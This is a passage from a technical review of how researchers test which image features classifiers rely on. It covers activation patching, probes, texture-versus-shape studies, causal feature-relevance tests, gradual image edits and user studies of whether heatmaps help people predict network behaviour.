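Testing on new photographs was important because, with many units and only ten pictures, the best match could have been luck. But all the new photographs showed dogs with floppy ears, so a unit that responded to the side of any dog's head might have done about as well. Photographs of dogs with pointed ears would help rule this out. The test also didn't remove the unit, so it doesn't show whether the network uses it to recognise dogs.

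### Removing an object and following the effect

The published experiment closest to a full test seems to be in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025). Huang and Chang removed objects from images, changed activations inside the network and trained probes, all with the same classifier. They took a 12-layer vision transformer that others had trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to count objects. The images contained one to ten black squares and rectangles, each exactly filling one or more of the transformer's patches. After fine-tuning, the network counted perfectly.

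A transformer of this kind keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, the CLS token, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token. In a typical experiment, one image contained objects A and B and the other contained only A, so the network answered 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Huang and Chang then used activation patching, which copies some activations from one run into the same place in another run and lets the network finish the second run with them.

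In the early layers, copying B's token into the image without B changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty patch over B changed it from 2 to 1. In the middle layers, copying the token for A had the same effects, which is surprising because A looks the same in both images. A's token must already have contained some information about the number of objects. Copying the CLS token changed the answer only in the last layers.

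They also trained probes to read the total count from one token at a time.

| Token | Layers where copying it changes the answer | Layers where the probe first exceeds 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Early and middle | Last |
| CLS | Last | Middle |

In the last layers, a probe could read the count from an object's token, even though replacing the token had no effect on the answer. Replacing it in the middle layers did change the answer, but the probe was much less accurate there.

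Further examples suggest that the trace in the middle layers was only rough. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. They found similar patterns across 20 pairs of images. They tentatively suggest that the CLS token is still collecting information in the middle layers, so later layers can overwrite a change to it, and that by the end of the network it no longer takes anything from the objects' tokens.

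The probes may have had low accuracy in the middle layers because they had too little training data. The training set had only 750 images, and each token has 768 activations, so a probe could easily have missed information that was there. However, the same number of images was enough in the last layers. A greater limitation is that black shapes on an empty background are much simpler than photographs. Huang and Chang also used the objects' known locations, rather than heatmaps, to choose which pixels to remove.

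Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, did a similar experiment on photographs, but without probes. They used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and two collections of pictures with misleading cues, such as birds that usually appear in front of either land or water. They made a copy of each picture without the cue and ran both versions. At each layer in turn, they replaced the original activations at the cue's position with those from the copy and measured

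(S(x) − S(swapped)) / (S(x) − S(cue removed))

where S is the logit of the predicted class. A value of 1 means that the swap undoes the cue's whole effect, and 0 means that it undoes none of it.

In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the network and the collection, the value dropped to a low level and stayed there for several layers. The drop typically came about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other positions, so changing the activations at its original position no longer removed that influence. This is a problem for Grad-CAM maps, which usually come from a late layer, because a bright cell's activation may be partly due to pixels elsewhere in the image.

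### A combined test with invented numbers

A test could start with a heatmap and measure how much of the highlighted pixels' effect passes through a particular network feature.

1. Train a probe for wheels on one layer of a classifier, and check it on new photographs.
2. Run the classifier on a photograph of a car. The logit for "car" is 12, and the wheel probe's reading is high.
3. Mask the pixels that a heatmap highlights, and run the classifier again. The logit falls to 7, and the probe's reading is low.
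4. Run the masked photograph once more, but restore the activations along the wheel direction to their original level, leaving all other directions as they are. The logit rises to 8.

If w is the wheel direction, scaled to length 1, the restored activations are

h(restored) = h(masked) + [(h(original) − h(masked)) · w] w

The share of the effect that passed through the wheel direction is

(8 − 7) / (12 − 7) = 1/5

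Masking lowered the logit by five points, and restoring the wheel direction raised it by one. The other four points must have depended on something else, such as the shine of the metal, or on the disruption caused by the mask. Someone who stopped after step 3 would have seen the logit and the probe's reading fall together, and might have concluded that the network recognises cars mainly by their wheels.

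*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) defines a similar ratio for networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. Its calculation starts from the original activations and replaces one component's activation with its value under the altered input, whereas step 4 starts from the masked photograph.

Masking the highlighted pixels has four possible outcomes.

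| | The wheel reading falls | The wheel reading stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The logit falls** | The pixels affect both. Step 4 is needed to find out whether the effect on the logit passes through the wheel direction. | The pixels matter, but probably through another feature. |
| **The logit stays the same** | The pixels feed a wheel feature that this decision doesn't need. | The pixels affect neither, or other pixels supply the same evidence. |

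The experiment also needs a control, because any mask can disturb a network. The experimenter should cover a patch of equal area elsewhere in the photograph, with the same baseline. If that lowers the logit from 12 to 11, about one point of the five-point drop may come from covering any part of the picture. If it lowers the logit to 7, the experiment is no evidence that the highlighted pixels are special. Several control patches would be better than one, since a single patch might cover something important. A similar control for step 4 is to restore a random direction by the same amount.

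### How the test could mislead

The direction a probe learns for wheels may also represent roads and metal, because most photographs of wheels show them too. Restoring that direction would then bring back some of the effect of the road and the metal, and the experimenter would attribute it to the wheel. Training the probe on photographs that separate them, such as wheels indoors and roads without vehicles, would help.

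Backup routes are harder to deal with. Suppose the highlighted region contains a wheel and a headlight, and the network adds five points to its score if it detects either of them. Masking the region removes both and lowers the score by five points. Restoring only the wheel brings back all five, but removing only the wheel from the intact photograph doesn't change the score, because the headlight is enough. If the network needs both, restoring only the wheel doesn't raise the score, while removing only the wheel lowers it by five points.

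| The network needs | Points regained by restoring the wheel | Points lost by removing the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Either feature | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both features | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls these two operations denoising and noising. An experimenter who does only one could conclude that the wheel feature accounts for the whole effect or for none of it, depending on which one they choose. The difference between the two results shows that the features interact.

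A linear probe may find no wheel even when the layer represents one, because the representation may take a form the probe can't read. A probe trained on whole photographs may also be unreliable on masked ones. Even an accurate probe's weights can be a poor guide to what the layer encodes, since some may only cancel noise, like the suppressor variables described earlier. Restoring activations along those weights could then bring back too little of the wheel feature or add something the original photograph never produced. A result of one point in five is therefore an estimate for one probe's direction, and the network's real wheel feature may account for more.

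### Learned feature dictionaries

The wheel test also requires someone to think of wheels in advance. A learned feature dictionary avoids this. It describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands, and the sparse autoencoder that usually learns these directions needs no labels. An experimenter could mask the highlighted pixels, see which dictionary features change, and restore those features one at a time.

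*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about images. It replaces the whole visual input with an average over many samples and estimates which parts of the model transmit the effect of this change to a given dictionary feature. For features that respond to spatial relations, the influence usually peaked in the middle layers. The estimate uses gradients and takes three passes through the model, instead of one run for every component. But it only approximates activation patching, and replacing the whole image can't show which pixels matter.

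An experiment on GPT-2, a small language model, suggests that such estimates need checking. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applied several attribution methods to the model's dictionary features while it processed film reviews, then changed the features and measured the effect on the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only about 0.2 to 0.3, and the rankings didn't reliably predict whether a change would raise or lower the preference.

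This comparison may be too harsh. The attribution methods were applied to a separate probe that classified reviews from the dictionary features with about 75% accuracy, while the interventions measured the language model's output. A score could be accurate for the probe but wrong for the model, because the model may not use a property that a probe can detect.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to add or delete words expressing an opinion, then checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activations had changed. The methods got 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, where guessing would get 0.5. Heatmaps had similar trouble with missing watermarks in the planted-feature experiments.

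## Changing a property of the image instead of its pixels

In the wheel test, researchers looked inside the network for a feature that a person had named. Researchers can also change a named property of the image, such as its texture or colour, and see whether the output changes. A heatmap can't replace this experiment because it marks only locations. If the bright pixels lie on a cat's flank, the network could be using the outline of the body, the texture of the fur or its colour, and masking the flank removes all three. Other properties have no specific location. Lightness, which Clark and colleagues varied, belongs to every pixel, and symmetry belongs to a whole shape.

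### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on images in which shape and texture point to different classes. One image was made with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to give a photographed cat the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1% and the repainted one "Indian elephant" with 63.9%. Its top three guesses for the repainted image had a combined probability of 99.9%, and none of them was a cat.

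They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, in 16 everyday categories. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose a category. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
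| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 81% |

Geirhos and colleagues trained the network in the last row on a version of ImageNet in which they had repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class. The same architecture can learn the opposite preference, so the preference for texture depends heavily on the training images.

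### Whether the networks really preferred texture

The images favour texture in several ways. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer also covers the background, so the elephant skin takes up more of the picture than the cat does. The textures also include colours and small shapes. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

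Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the images are hard to recognise at all. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet classes, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. The shape bias ignores all other answers, so a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score, 80%, as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

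Even with perfect images, setting texture against shape shows only which has more influence on the network's answer. Suppose a network gives each possible answer three points if the texture matches and two if the shape matches. A cat repainted with elephant skin gets three points for "elephant" and two for "cat", so the network answers "elephant" every time. But shape still supplies two fifths of the "cat" score for an ordinary photograph of a cat.

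Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one property at a time, without adding a competing one. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 by 6 grid | Smoothed | Greyscale |
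|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear, and not on texture. But smoothing and shuffling didn't change the images equally. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates straight edges that weren't in the original photograph. The basic ResNet-50 may have done worse on shuffled images than on smoothed ones partly because shuffling is a more drastic change.

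Kim and colleagues collected some images that contain mostly shape and others that contain mostly texture, and scored networks by how high they ranked the right class. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these images, where 0.5 means no preference. Its texture preference on the cue-conflict images was 0.77. These studies suggest that the older networks used both properties and that cue-conflict images such as the elephant-skinned cat exaggerated their dependence on texture.

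### Newer models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have a shape bias closer to people's on the original test, but still well below it. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues measured shape biases of about 53% to 74% when the models chose from a list of classes (*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, 2024). CLIP alone scored about 60%. Rewording the question could move the shape bias as low as 49% or as high as 72%.

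In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on seven other conflicts and collected ten human answers for every image. In one conflict, the name of one object was written across a picture of another. People chose the pictured object 67.5% of the time, Gemma-4-12B 93.4% and InternVL3.5-8B 56.7%. Another combined the coarse, blurry structure of one picture with the fine detail of a second. People chose the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, and Gemma-4-12B 44.1%.

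When the question told the four models in the main comparison to go by the written word, they did so at least 98% of the time, but they followed instructions to use coarse structure or to use fine detail at most 68% of the time. So the property such a model uses can depend on the question as well as the image, and instructions affect the use of some properties much more than others.

### Comparing images of the same class

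Some properties are hard to edit. Making a skin lesion less symmetrical also changes its area, border and average colour, and there are countless ways to do it. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test that uses existing images instead. It begins with a structural causal model of training and prediction:

- The true class influences which images are in the training set. It also influences the properties of a new image, including the property of interest, X.
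- The training set and the training procedure determine the network's weights.
- The weights and some of the new image's properties determine the prediction, P.

A correlation between a property X and the network's prediction P doesn't show that X helps determine P. If most dogs in a collection have dark fur, dark fur will correlate with the prediction "dog" even if the network uses only the ears.

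Reimers and colleagues use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle. If two variables are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or a third variable causes both. The prediction can't cause a property of the image, because the network computes the prediction after the image exists. In this model, the only possible common cause is the true class. A conditional independence test therefore holds the class fixed, for example by comparing dogs only with other dogs, and checks whether the prediction still varies with a property such as fur colour. If the two are dependent given the true class, the property must be a cause of the prediction. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least as much dependence as was observed if the property and the prediction were independent given the class.

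They illustrated the method with small, noisy images of a box or a cross. The network had only one filter, so they could see which pattern it had learned. Seven patterns each distinguish a box from a cross, and all seven correlated almost perfectly with the output (r² of 0.978 or more). Once the class was held fixed, only the pattern that matched the filter was significantly related to the output. The p-values for the other six were between 0.38 and 0.98.

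The main medical example was a classifier for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. Dermatologists use symmetry to distinguish kinds of lesion. Reimers and colleagues counted the axes along which each lesion was nearly symmetrical and tested whether each of the classifier's two scores depended on this number. They found a dependence for seborrheic keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma (p = 0.632), and concluded that the classifier used symmetry only for seborrheic keratosis. The positive result is fairly weak, though it would remain just significant after correcting for two tests. The negative result doesn't prove that the melanoma score is independent of symmetry.

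This method examines the classifier's learned mapping from images to predictions as a whole, while a heatmap explains the decision about one image. It tests whether a property matters across a collection of images, because a single photograph supplies only one value of the property and one prediction, which can't show whether the two vary together. It also works for properties that a heatmap can't mark. For one classifier of everyday photographs, the vertical position of an object affected the score for 51 of 80 classes, and the horizontal position for only 10. This difference is plausible because the training procedure randomly flipped images left to right.

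However, holding the class fixed doesn't remove every other explanation. Among melanomas, the less symmetrical ones might also be larger, and a network that used only size would then appear to use symmetry. Reimers and colleagues accept that their test can't separate a property from others that carry the same information. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (2023), for example, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues applied the test to a network that predicted from drone photographs whether cauliflowers were ready to harvest. The test indicated that the network used the recording date, which isn't visible in the photographs. The date was related to the weather, the brightness of the picture and the growth of the plants, so the network was presumably using one of those.

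The test also gives only a yes or no. It doesn't measure how much the property matters or whether more of it raises or lowers the score.

### Editing one property gradually

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, return to a single image and change one named property in small steps. They use an image-editing model that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". The model builds the edited picture by removing noise from it repeatedly. At each step it estimates the noise both with and without the instruction, and combines the two estimates:

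estimate = e(without) + s × [e(with) − e(without)]

The number s controls how strongly the instruction affects the result. (A second setting, which Penzel and Denzler keep fixed, controls how closely the result follows the original photograph.) For one light-furred dog, they raised s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which gives 92 pictures with increasingly dark fur. They ran the classifier on the series and calculated

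effect of X = average over the series of |∂F/∂X|

where F is the classifier's output and the gradient is estimated from neighbouring pictures. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

Suppose five pictures get "cat" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The differences between neighbours are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is about 0.2. Taking absolute values keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. If grey hair makes a face look older to a classifier but bleached white hair makes it look young again, comparing only the first and last pictures would miss the effect.

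Random jumps in the output can also produce a high score. To check for them, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and compare the original score with the shuffled ones. In the example, the order 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 gives a score of 0.6. A smooth response usually scores lower than its shuffled versions, so the test detects whether the output changes in an orderly way, regardless of how much it changes.

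The method was tested on three classifiers that distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. The table gives the results for a light-furred dog.

| Training images | Effect of darker fur | Answer changes? | Effect of darker background | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
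| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

Fur colour had a much larger effect than the background, and only the two biased networks changed their predictions. But the ordinary network's score for fur was almost as high as theirs, so the score alone wouldn't have identified the biased networks. The difference was clearer when Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set. The average effects were 0.0015 for the ordinary network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. All six results in the table were statistically significant, including the effect of 0.00006, so a significant result here doesn't mean that the effect was important.

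In the paper's supplement, Penzel and Denzler show heatmaps for the same dog. Many of them highlight the head, which doesn't reveal whether the network was using its shape, the ears or the colour of the fur. Penzel and Denzler also apply the test of Reimers and colleagues to the three networks, with three different independence tests. Two of the independence tests indicated that all three networks used fur colour, and the other indicated that none did. By contrast, the edited pictures show directly how the output changes as the fur gets darker.

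Penzel and Denzler also tested how well their score and six attribution methods predicted whether an edit would change a network's answer. For the attribution methods, they based each prediction on how much the heatmap changed between the original and the edited picture. Their score was right 84.3% and 82.2% of the time for the two biased networks, while the best attribution method for each reached 67.7% and 67.1%. This comparison is unfair to heatmaps because the score is calculated from the outputs for the edited pictures. Those outputs already show whether the answer changed, so comparing the answers before and after the edit would be right every time.

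An experiment with faces makes a better case for studying single images. Penzel and Denzler trained networks to distinguish young people from old ones, testing them before training and after each of 100 rounds. In one photograph of a young person, greying the hair changed the answer of one network, DenseNet121, in 86 of the 101 tests. In a second photograph, it had almost no effect on any of the networks. Penzel and Denzler suggest that visible makeup, which is associated with youth in the training data, may have outweighed the hair. A property that generally affects a network's answers may therefore have little effect on its answer for a particular image.

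### When the edit changes something else

The method depends on the edit changing only the intended property. Penzel and Denzler asked the editing model to darken or brighten the background without changing the fur, but some edits failed. In one case the background hardly changed but the animal did, and in another the model replaced the animal. They then used a simple formula to darken or brighten the pixels near the edges of the picture. The strongest of these edits still made the ordinary network label some dogs as cats, perhaps because the formula also affected the animals.

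They recommend looking at the edited pictures, which would show whether the editing model had replaced the dog. A faint pattern added to the fur could still go unseen, and networks can respond to patterns that people don't notice. Blackening fur may also hide its texture, and the effect of the lost texture would then be mistaken for an effect of colour. One control would be to run the same editing model with an instruction that should change nothing, such as asking for light fur on a dog that already has it. Another would be to change the colour with ordinary image software and see whether the network responds in the same way.

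Simpler edits leave less room for error. In one medical archive, photographs of harmless moles often include large coloured patches beside the skin. Penzel and Denzler trained networks on data in which half of the mole photographs had such patches, then gradually blended patches into photographs of melanomas. The effect was 0.0053 on a ResNet18 trained with patches and 0.0006 on one trained without them. On average, the network trained with patches changed its answer from melanoma to harmless. The edit was easy to control because a patch is an object with a location, but a heatmap could have marked it for the same reason. Edits of texture or colour are harder to control, and a heatmap can't separate those properties.

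### Properties nobody has named

Both methods require the experimenter to name a property in advance, as linear probes do. Reimers and colleagues suggest using heatmaps to find candidates. If the heatmaps keep highlighting a lesion, for example, a researcher could test its shape, symmetry and average colour in turn. Heatmaps are useful for this even if they can't show which of those properties matters. They don't help with properties such as position.

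The list of candidates may still leave out what the network uses. Reimers and colleagues tested a classifier that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows, which differ mainly in the yellow patches near the eyes and the white marking on the throat. Across 120 photographs, they found no dependence on the size or colour of either marking, with p-values from 0.33 to 0.45, though the test could have missed a modest effect with so few photographs. If the result is right, the classifier uses something else to tell the birds apart, possibly a pattern people have no word for. In that case, no one could write an instruction to edit the pattern or measure it for an independence test.

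## Whether people can predict the network from a heatmap

Someone who picks a property to test from a heatmap is guessing at what the network uses. Researchers check how good these guesses are by asking people to predict what the network will do. If a heatmap conveys the causes of a decision, a person who has studied it should be able to predict how the output will change when the image changes, or what label the network will give a new image.

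The ability to predict a model's output with the help of an explanation is called simulatability. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which used a bird classifier, counts a prediction as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. If a model labels 95% of photographs correctly, someone who ignores the heatmaps and just names each object correctly will predict its output 95% of the time, so the test needs to include plenty of images that the model gets wrong.

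The test also needs a comparison with people who see no explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people predicted a model's behaviour better after seeing explanations than before. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same design for explanations that language models write about their own answers. But people may do better the second time just from practice, so Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gave heatmaps to some participants and none to others.

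### Why ratings are not enough

Many studies ask people how good a heatmap looks, rather than testing whether they can predict the network from it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. A map that fits the viewer's expectations can get a high rating even if it is wrong about the network. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023) also found that the way a heatmap was drawn affected whether people thought it lined up with an object.

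In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at images with their heatmaps and judged which of two concepts had mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared participants' ratings with their predictions. The 166 participants, mostly graduates in information technology, each saw heatmaps from one of three methods for a ResNet-50. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with heatmaps, estimated how often the network got that class right, and said which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. The estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Satisfaction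 and trust ratings did not differ between the groups, so they would not have revealed Grad-CAM's small advantage. Guided backpropagation had the best results on four of seven automatic measures, including deletion, even though Grad-CAM led to more accurate estimates. Every participant saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether even Grad-CAM helped people predict the network better than they could have without heatmaps.

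### Heatmaps that are known to be right

People might predict the network's answers badly because the heatmap is wrong or because they can't use a correct one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated the two by simulating the AI. Their 200 participants saw jagged line graphs, each with an added peak or valley. The simulated AI answered A for a peak and B for a valley. Random bumps of similar size made the added peak or valley hard to spot, so participants needed the heatmap to find it. The heatmap marked the place but did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley.

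For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it only partly covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

| Highlight on the right place | Participants | Average accuracy | Could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
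| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would get 10 of the 20 graphs right on average. With 70% or less of the highlight in the right place, nobody got more than 15 right. The difference between the top two groups was too uncertain to interpret. Even with a perfectly placed highlight, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 right, and many of the others did little better than chance. Of those 23, nine described the wrong rule and two described none. These eleven may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, or they may have found the pattern hard to put into words.

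Of the participants shown the least accurate heatmaps, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown fully accurate ones. Participants' ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly showed almost no correlation when they were not. The ratings were therefore least informative when the heatmaps were wrong and a warning would be most useful.

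Line graphs are a hard case because people can't recognise anything in them. The study also had no group without a highlight, so the scores near 50% could mean either that the misplaced highlights were useless or that they drew attention away from the right place.

### Snow, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues used photographs and real networks, with 1,150 participants recruited online. They set three tasks:

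- The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- The second distinguished two families of plants from their leaves, which a person can't do by shape alone.
- The third was an ImageNet ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the first and third tasks, the network had misclassified half of the images, so participants could not rely on knowing the animals. Each participant completed three sessions, each with five training images and seven test images. Heatmaps appeared only during training. A control group saw maps of what tends to catch people's eye in a picture, which do not depend on the network. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the network's label in the last session.

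| Heatmap seen in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Input × gradient | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Colin and colleagues measure usefulness by dividing people's accuracy at predicting the network with heatmaps by the accuracy without them. For Grad-CAM on the huskies, this is 84.1/62.9, or about 1.34. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount on the huskies, as did the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. These results are the best evidence that people can learn something about a network from heatmaps,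 and they also show that the benefit depends on the task.

Deletion scores did not explain the difference. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. Someone who sees heat on the snow can easily guess that the network uses snow. But both kinds of fox have ears, so someone who sees heat on the ears still can't tell whether the network uses their shape, their width or something else. Consistent with this explanation, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways, but the explanation fits the earlier experiments on texture and colour, where one location could contain several properties.

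Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) had earlier reported similarly mixed results in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Relevance propagation helped people notice some features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

### Looking for faults

Developers often want to know whether a network is safe to use, which doesn't require predicting every label. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the network's labels and heatmaps from one of three methods. They then rated how likely they were to recommend selling the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

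The median ratings for a normal network were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a network that relied on a misleading cue in the training data, they were 2, 2 and 3. So the first two kinds of heatmap seemed to make testers more suspicious, but some still recommended the faulty network. Testers firmly rejected networks with other faults, such as training on wrong labels or a randomised top layer, but said this was mainly because the predicted labels were wrong, and rarely because of the heatmaps.

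The follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), had 200 participants and included a group who saw only the network's labels. The researchers warned some participants that the network might rely on a misleading cue. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user names, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table gives the median recommendations.

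| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Labels only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad lowered the rating of the faulty network by a point compared with labels alone, but left it in the middle of the scale. Only TCAV with a warning led people to reject the network, and TCAV requires someone to name the cue first. These ratings are an indirect measure, because a participant might notice the cue without considering it a reason to reject the network. In Colin and colleagues' study, participants had to predict labels, and they noticed the network's use of the background without being told about it. The task also showed them many of the network's mistakes, which may have helped as much as being asked to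 predict labels.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps for networks that did and did not rely on a text tag. They checked this by adding the tag to pictures. A network counted as relying on it if this changed the answer to the tag's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. On dog photographs with the tag, the gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map of the tag for the network that relied on it, and 0.76 for the normal one. On X-rays of hands, the figures were 0.65 and 0.56. A user who saw heat on the tag could therefore easily accuse the wrong network. (The tag may still have changed the normal network's logits without changing its answer, in which case some heat would be correct.)

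### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

The most direct test of causal understanding is whether people can predict the effect of an intervention. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues ran this test with synthetic feature visualisations rather than heatmaps. A program generates these images to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible.

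Participants saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a photograph that strongly activated it. A grey or coloured square covered a different part of each copy. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible, and participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Fifty online participants took the test for each type of reference image, and two of the researchers also took it.

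| Reference images | Online participants | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the unit | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. Always choosing the copy that showed the main object more clearly would have scored 63%.

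These scores don't show how well people would do with heatmaps. But the participants with no reference images beat chance by ten points, so without such a group, researchers studying heatmaps could mistake common sense about photographs for understanding of the network. The design would also have to change so that participants study heatmaps of some photographs and then predict the effect of covering parts of others. If they had a heatmap of the same photograph, they could just pick the square that covered less heat, which would test the heatmap rather than their understanding. *VITAL* (2025) reuses the original test for newer feature visualisations.

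### From bright pixels to "the network saw a dog"

People who look at a heatmap of a dog often conclude that the network saw the dog there. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The pixels around the ears are bright.
2. Those pixels therefore affected the network's output.
3. The pixels show a dog's ears.
4. The network therefore recognised the ears.

Covering the ears and running the network again can test the second step. The third step is usually true, but it comes from the viewer's own eyesight. The fourth step doesn't follow even if the first three are correct, because the network could be responding to the fur's colour or to a pattern with no name. Carter and colleagues' volunteers, for instance, could rarely recognise an image from the few pixels that were enough for the network. To support the fourth step, a researcher has to measure the network's internal features or change the ears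 in specific ways.

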